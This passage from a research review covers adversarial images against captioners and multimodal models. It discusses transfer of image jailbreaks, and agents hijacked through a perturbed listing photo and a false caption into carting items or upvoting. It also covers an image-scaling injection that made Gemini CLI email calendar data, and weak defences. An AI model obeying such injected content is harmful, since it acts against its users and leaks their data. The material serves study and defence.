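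For comparison, Zeng and colleagues ran feature matching with the victim's own encoder, an attack from *I See Dead People* (2023), and then repeated it with CLIP's encoder in its place. The table gives METEOR scores against the target sentence, with an average change of up to 25 grey levels per pixel value:

| Attack | ViT-GPT2 | Show-Attend-and-Tell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 0.210 |
| Feature matching with CLIP | 0.206 | 0.211 |
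| Feature matching with the victim's encoder | 0.414 | 0.382 |
| Ask, Attend, Attack | 0.696 | 0.855 |
| The same, without Ask | 0.398 | 0.364 |

Matching CLIP features had no effect on either victim model, which is consistent with earlier failures to transfer attacks between captioners with different CNNs. Neither victim uses CLIP, and unlike M-Attack, the attack did not use cropping or multiple surrogates.

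In the last row, the search did slightly worse than feature matching with the victim's encoder when it had no words from the first stage. With those words, it made a captioner write "a bird is flying through the air", which differs from the target only by the added "the". But when the target was "a giraffe is eating grass", the caption was "a person is cutting a piece of food". As with Chen and colleagues' targets, the high scores are for text that the victim readily writes.

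The search has an advantage over matching a picture when the attacker wants particular words. In one example, Stable Diffusion drew a suitable picture for the target "a man is watching tv", but the captioner described it as "a man sitting on a chair next to a fire hydrant". Even a perfect match to the picture's features would have produced the wrong sentence. Zeng and colleagues call this semantic loss, and their search avoids it by comparing the caption directly with the target sentence.

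The changes are large, however. An average change of 25 grey levels means an RMS change of at least 25, more than Xiaojun Xu and colleagues' limit of 20. The search also needs many queries. With 40 images in the population and an average of 46 rounds, the final stage alone takes roughly 1,900, and Zeng and colleagues note that a provider could stop the attack by limiting queries. *AICAttack* (2024) also combines attention with differential evolution to attack captioners. Neither result is evidence that such a search would work on a large closed model.

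### Why forced text rarely transfers

The transfer results so far concern descriptions. Attempts to transfer attacks that force a model to output a chosen text have mostly failed. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 open models and optimized images to make a model comply with harmful requests. Their loss was the log-probability loss summed over many pairs of requests and replies. Claude 3 Opus, another language model, judged how harmful and helpful the replies were.

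Every adversarial image worked on the model used to make it, usually within 500 optimization steps, but none worked on a different model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. An image optimized on eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

Attacks transferred only between near-copies. On models that started from identical weights and differed only in some additional training data, the harmfulness score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model originally attacked. Attacking an ensemble of eight near-copies brought the score close to the maximum on most targets, but still failed on a model whose connector had gone through a separate first stage of training. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't attack any closed models, and they stress that their failures don't prove transfer is impossible.

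The harmful content probably isn't what stops these attacks from transferring between models. Safety training didn't affect how fast an attack succeeded or whether it transferred. Bailey and colleagues, using two models as surrogates, had also failed to transfer images that force harmless text.

The structure of these models offers a better explanation. The reply is *L*(*C*(*f*(*I*))), where *f* is the vision encoder, *C* the connector and *L* the language model. An embedding attack tries to make *f*(*I′*) resemble *f*(*I<sub>g</sub>*) for a real picture *I<sub>g</sub>*. If the two also look similar to the victim's encoder, the victim's connector and language model produce a reply that fits *I<sub>g</sub>*, because they have learned to describe real pictures. An attack that forces text needs features that make one particular *C* and *L* produce a reply that no ordinary picture would cause.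 Another model's connector may turn the same features into something harmless. The surrogates' gradients then have little in common, so averaging them across an ensemble preserves little.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) developed the second half of this explanation with a simple model in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. A network computes *w*·*φ*(*x*), where *φ*(*x*) is its internal representation of the input. A second network computes the same function, but its representation is rotated by a matrix *Q*. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally, but adding the same change *δ* to both representations shifts the first output by *w*·*δ* and the second by *w*·*Qδ*. In two dimensions, with *w* = *δ* = (1, 0) and a rotation of 90 degrees, the first output moves by 1 and the second doesn't move. For a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the second network keeps on average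 about √(2/(π*H*)) of the effect, or 1.2% when *H* is 4,096.

They argue that an image acts on a multimodal language model more like a change to its internal representation than like ordinary input, because each model's connector translates images in its own way. In support of this, they found that no two of the models they compared represented the same images similarly after the connector. Text that forces harmful replies did transfer between models of the same family, with success rates from 0 to 100%.

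The argument does not hold for all altered images, since M-Attack and its successors transfer to closed models. Gupta and colleagues did not test embedding matching. Zhang and colleagues instead distinguish between the two kinds of attack, and attribute the success of attacks that change descriptions to visual representations that different models share. A direct comparison would require optimizing both kinds of image on the same surrogate models and testing them on the same victim models.

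Another experiment suggests that forced text gets lost at the connector. Gupta and colleagues skipped the encoder and connector and optimized the vectors that enter the language model. These vectors did transfer between language models, so different language models respond to them in similar ways. But a user of a closed model can submit only an image, and the model's own encoder and connector determine which vectors it becomes.

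## Which assumptions about attacker and victim changed?

Researchers who attacked captioners and VQA systems between 2017 and 2020 usually had the victim's weights, knew the question in advance and fed the altered image directly into a single network. An attacker of a deployed multimodal language model can rarely count on all three. The table compares the two periods and shows whether each change mainly helps the attacker or the victim.

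| | 2017–2020 | Now | Mainly helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Full access, or at least the victim's CNN | None for the main closed models; full access to open models and components | Defender, unless one component is open |
| Question or prompt | Known to the attacker, or absent | Written by a user the attacker doesn't know | Defender |
| Possible outputs | About 3,000 answers, or ordinary captions | Any text, including instructions | Attacker |
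| Choice of words | Greedy decoding or beam search | Often random sampling | Defender, slightly |
| Image processing | One resize to a fixed size | Resizing, tiling, compression, sometimes zooming | Either side |
| Reasoning | None | Sometimes thousands of tokens | Defender, slightly |
| Victim | One network | Often several models and tools | Either side |
| Source of the image | The researcher | Often a third party who wants to deceive a user or the user's software | Attacker |
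| Result of a wrong output | A wrong sentence | Possibly a purchase, a message or leaked data | Attacker |

### A web agent with an open captioner

An agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions for a user, such as clicking and typing on web pages. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on agents in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a shopping site, a classified-ads site and a forum. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who can alter only their own listing. They may change each pixel value of one photograph by at most 16 grey levels, and the photograph fills less than 5% of the page.

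Wu and colleagues wrote 200 tasks, each with a user's request, a different goal for the attacker and a program that checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. In some tasks, the attacker tries to make the agent get a fact about an item wrong, such as its colour, its price or the seller's email address. In others, the attacker tries to make it take an action, such as putting the item in the cart or upvoting a post. They kept only requests that an existing agent could carry out without an attack, and they started each run on the page with the altered photograph. The success rates therefore apply to an agent that has already reached that page.

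The attack targets a small open captioner, which developers often add to an agent because it improves performance. The captioner describes each image on the page, and the language model receives these descriptions along with a screenshot. The attacker can compute gradients through the captioner even when the language model is closed, as GPT-4o is. The attack uses the log-probability loss that Chen and colleagues used on Show-and-Tell, but replaces the norm penalty with a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. The captioner doesn't receive the user's request, so the attacker doesn't need to know it.

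Chen and colleagues had taken their target sentences from the captioner's own descriptions of other photographs, but Wu and colleagues wrote new ones, such as "The seller is actually David Lee, not Alexander Chatterjee!" The captioner reproduced 11 of their 12 published targets word for word. The published examples may be favourable ones, but they show that an attacker can force a captioner to write sentences it would almost certainly never write about an ordinary photograph. Chen and colleagues' test had not shown whether this was possible.

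Chen and colleagues' attack ended with the false caption. In Wu and colleagues' attack, a language model receives the caption as information about the page and may act on it. The captioner included the attacker's text in 92% of its captions. The agent then achieved the attacker's goal in 31% of the tasks with GPT-4o and 67% with the older GPT-4V. Wu and colleagues' best guess for the difference is that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources.

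They also tested attackers with other kinds of access, again on agents that use GPT-4o:

| What the attacker changes | How the agent handles images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the listing | Screenshot | 40% |
| The photograph, using the captioner's weights | Open captioner and screenshot | 31% |
| The photograph, using public CLIP encoders | GPT-4o's own captions and screenshot | 19% |
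| The photograph, using public CLIP encoders | Screenshot only | 10% |

The attacker didn't have the captioner's weights, so they used four CLIP encoders as surrogates. The attack moved the photograph's embedding towards a description the attacker chose and away from a description of the original photograph.

### When one model checks another

An agent can also include a model that checks the main model's actions. Wu and colleagues tried an evaluator, which reviews the finished attempt and can send the agent back for a second attempt with written advice, and a value function, which scores several possible actions at each step so that the agent can take the best. They simulated an attack on any component by giving it the false caption, and protected it by giving it the true one. Without a checking model, the success rate was 31%.

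| Checking model | Only the main model attacked | Both attacked | Only the checking model attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function | 26% | 38% | 8% |

A checking model helps only if the attacker can't reach it. A deceived one may do harm, for example because it sometimes rejects a correct attempt and advises the agent to do what the attacker wants. This harm is less certain than the lack of benefit, because the differences are small and 5 points correspond to 10 of the 200 tasks.

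Most of the defences tested did little. Telling GPT-4o to trust the images over their descriptions didn't lower the attack's success rate, and having it paraphrase the untrusted text lowered the rate only from 31% to 27.5%. The best defence had GPT-4o describe each image separately and replace any caption that didn't match, which brought the rate close to zero. But this requires many more calls to the model, because 70% of the pages had more than ten images. An attacker can also target the new descriptions directly. The CLIP attack corrupted 38% of the captions that GPT-4o wrote itself, so an attack adapted to this defence could succeed up to 38% of the time.

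### Weights, prompts and wording

Keeping a model's weights secret helps protect it, as the drop in attack success from 31% to 10% in the agent experiments shows. Adding one component with public weights can remove much of this protection. Transfer attacks can overcome part of what remains, and they worked better in tests where the model saw only the altered picture than in the agent experiments, where the picture was part of a cluttered screenshot.

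Not knowing the user's prompt also makes an attack harder, though an attacker can overcome much of this difficulty by optimizing over many prompts. The open captioner takes no user prompt, so someone who attacks a 2024 agent through it does not face this difficulty, just as Chen and colleagues did not.

Open-ended output helps the attacker because a system that can write any sentence can also write an instruction, which another program may follow. A 2017 VQA system could only return an answer from its list, so the worst it could do was give a wrong answer such as "tennis".

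Random sampling makes exact wording harder to force. Suppose that each word of a ten-word target has only one likely alternative and leads it by one logit, the lead that Chen and colleagues required. Greedy decoding then always writes the target. If the model instead samples each word, it picks each target word with probability 0.73 and writes the whole sentence only about 4% of the time. With a lead of 5 logits, it succeeds about 94% of the time. Sampling therefore hinders only attacks that stop at a narrow lead, and the log-probability loss keeps widening the lead. An attacker whose picture reaches thousands of users may also accept a success rate well below 100%. Wu and colleagues switched sampling off, so their results don't show how much it would have protected the agents.

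### Resizing, cropping and zooming

Show-and-Tell's CNN received every image at one fixed size. Today, a website may compress an image, an application may shrink it, and the model may cut it into tiles and encode each one separately. Each step can damage an optimized perturbation, but the attack in *Attention Hijacking* usually survived such changes, and M-Attack uses random crops to prepare its perturbations for them.

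Rescaling the image before sending it to GPT-4V had little effect on the success of Wu and colleagues' CLIP attack. The image's size during optimization mattered much more, and the attack worked best on a small version, 180 pixels across. Wu and colleagues think a larger image gives the optimizer more freedom to overfit to the surrogates.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that look harmless at full size but reveal written instructions when an application scales them down. The simplest scaling method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest. With blocks of 16 pixels, an attacker can set the kept pixel to a brightness of 180 and leave the other 15 at 20. The block then has an average brightness of 30 and still looks dark to a person, but the model receives 180. Other methods use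 weighted averages, so the attacker has to solve for pixel values that produce the desired result.

The attacker needs to know the image-scaling method but doesn't need the model's weights. Trail of Bits identified the method by sending test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles. The attack worked on several products, including Google Assistant and Gemini's web interface. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool, an uploaded picture made the model email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool's connection to Zapier, an automation service, used default settings that let the model act without asking the user.

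Some recent models can crop and enlarge parts of an image while they reason. *VisualNeedle* (2026) measures how much they depend on the enlarged views, using questions about small details in crowded scenes. With a working crop tool, GPT-5.4 answered 31.22% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 56.00%. Replacing every returned crop with a black image lowered their accuracy to 8.33% and 12.00%, respectively. Blurred crops lowered it almost as much.

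Other evidence suggests that some models rely on their crops much less. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports that recent studies found that most of the improvement from training models to use visual tools comes from the models' own abilities, not from the images the tools return. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) audits only open crop-and-zoom models and does not settle whether its conclusions extend to closed ones. The questions in *VisualNeedle* are also designed to require a closer look.

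None of these papers tests adversarial images, and there appears to be no published test of such images on a model that zooms while it reasons. Zooming could help the model by giving it a second view, in which the noise may no longer work. It could also help the attacker by making the altered picture fill more of the view, as it did in a simulation by Wu and colleagues. They placed four pictures on a blank page and asked the model to select the first one that matched the attacker's description. With pictures 128 pixels wide, the attack succeeded 29% of the time on a 2,048-pixel page and 45% on a 512-pixel page. When the page also had text describing the original picture, the rates were 13% and 22%. A model that zooms in on a product photograph might crop out such text.

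### Does longer reasoning help?

A model that reasons before answering could detect that an odd first reading doesn't fit the rest of the picture. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on OpenAI's o1 models. As the models reasoned for longer, the success rate of text attacks often fell towards zero, but the success rate of altered images fell much less. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, reported that second decline as from 46% to 39%.

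That test used Attack-Bard, a fixed set of 200 images that other researchers had optimized on surrogate models to fool Google's Bard, with changes of up to 16 grey levels. Any wrong label counted as a successful attack, so the test doesn't measure how often an attacker gets a chosen answer. Longer reasoning also raised accuracy on the unaltered images, so part of the 7-point improvement may come from better recognition in general rather than resistance to the noise. Nobody had optimized the images against o1, so an attack adapted to that model could do better.

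McDonald and colleagues argue that reasoning helps only if the vision encoder already gives the model a usable picture. They compared the original LLaVA with two versions trained on adversarial images. One uses the FARE encoder, and the other, Delta2-LLaVA, went through adversarial training on a much larger scale. Each model chose among 30 labels for the Attack-Bard images, with and without written reasoning:

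| Model | Clean images: direct answer | With reasoning | Attacked images: direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| With FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

They report a significant benefit under attack only for the two hardened models, but this depends on their strict threshold of 0.01. LLaVA's gain of 6.5 points has a *p*-value of 0.042 and is only six images smaller than FARE's gain of 9.5 points. The encoder made a larger difference than the reasoning did. InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length, provides better evidence for their hypothesis. Thousands of tokens of reasoning made it significantly more robust only after they had hardened its encoder.

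They also ran white-box targeted attacks, such as making a model call a football a cube. As a defence, they prompted the model to believe the text if it conflicted with the image, then stated up to five times that the ball was round. With changes of up to 64 grey levels, five repetitions raised the average number of steps for a successful attack from 25.4 to 63.2 on Delta2-LLaVA, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 on LLaVA. This is weak evidence for a practical defence, because the prompt already contains the correct answer and repeating a sentence is not the same as reasoning. Even 63 steps is very few for an attacker, since Schlarmann and Hein ran up to 5,000.

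The successful attacks on Delta2-LLaVA had to change the picture visibly, by making the ball's shape more like a cube. Against a hardened model, the attacker may have to put something resembling the false object in the picture, which a person could also notice.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that more reasoning made language models less robust if the attacker could access the intermediate steps. The agents with an evaluator or a value function also spent extra computation on each task, and they became easier to attack once the false caption reached every component.

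### Is invisible noise ever the cheapest attack?

In the early experiments, the researcher supplied the photograph and the only result was a wrong caption or answer, so no user was deceived. Now a seller who posts an altered photograph can affect many shoppers through their AI agents, even if no shopper looks at it. The seller benefits only if the model's output contains the content the seller chose. *VisInject* criticizes reported success rates of 60 to 80% for such attacks because they count replies that the image merely disturbed together with replies that contained the attacker's chosen content.

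An attacker who can make a model produce the content they want may still have an easier way to get it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found no compelling example of a real system that someone would want to attack and where the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, had introduced the fast gradient sign method, which started much of this research.

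Gilmer and colleagues' best-known case is the altered stop sign. Making a subtle pattern that fools a self-driving car takes expertise, and the pattern may fail in a different light or from a different angle. An attacker could knock the sign over without expertise or luck, and cars must cope with missing signs anyway because the wind also blows them over. Gilmer and colleagues add that pixel norms poorly measure what people notice. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is a large change in any norm, but most people would miss it.

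The agent experiments support this view. Writing an instruction into the text of a listing succeeded 40% of the time against agents that use GPT-4o, more often than any of the attacks on the photograph, and it needs no gradients or surrogate models. If the aim is only to make the agent believe that a black car is red, the seller can post a photograph of a red car. Embedding matching can't achieve more than secretly swapping one picture for another, as Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues pointed out, so an attacker who can swap the pictures openly doesn't need it.

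Wu, Shah and colleagues reply that altered images are harder to detect and easier to deny. A listing that orders agents to buy the product is evidence of fraud, while slight noise in a photograph could come from compression. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an attacker benefits from deniability and from staying undetected for longer. They object only to requiring that changes be invisible, since an attacker who fails with invisible noise can use something more visible.

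The balance may shift as developers get better at stopping prompt injection, an attack in which web pages or other content contain written instructions for the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, lists prompt injection among the tests for agents. The Decoder reports from the card that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though only with the Auto Mode setting turned on. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8.

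The card's summary of agent tests doesn't list perturbed images separately, though Anthropic may have included them in its prompt-injection tests. But a low success rate for hidden instructions is weak evidence that a model would resist a photograph altered to make it see a red car instead of a black one, because that photograph contains no instruction to detect. Outside researchers included Opus 5 in their transfer tests with altered images.

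Attackers can also use image scaling to hide written instructions without optimizing noise against a model. Trail of Bits recommends that applications avoid downscaling or show users the picture the model receives. Its main advice is to require the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. This confirmation could also stop an action prompted by a false caption, because it doesn't depend on how the image was manipulated.

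Noise has its clearest advantage when a person and a model look at the same picture and the attacker wants them to reach different conclusions, for example when a model identifies a photograph of one person as someone else. Even then, the person usually sees only the altered copy, so it has to look natural but doesn't have to match the original. Limiting changes to 8 or 16 grey levels is therefore often stricter than a real attack requires, and success rates measured this way may understate what a real attacker could achieve.
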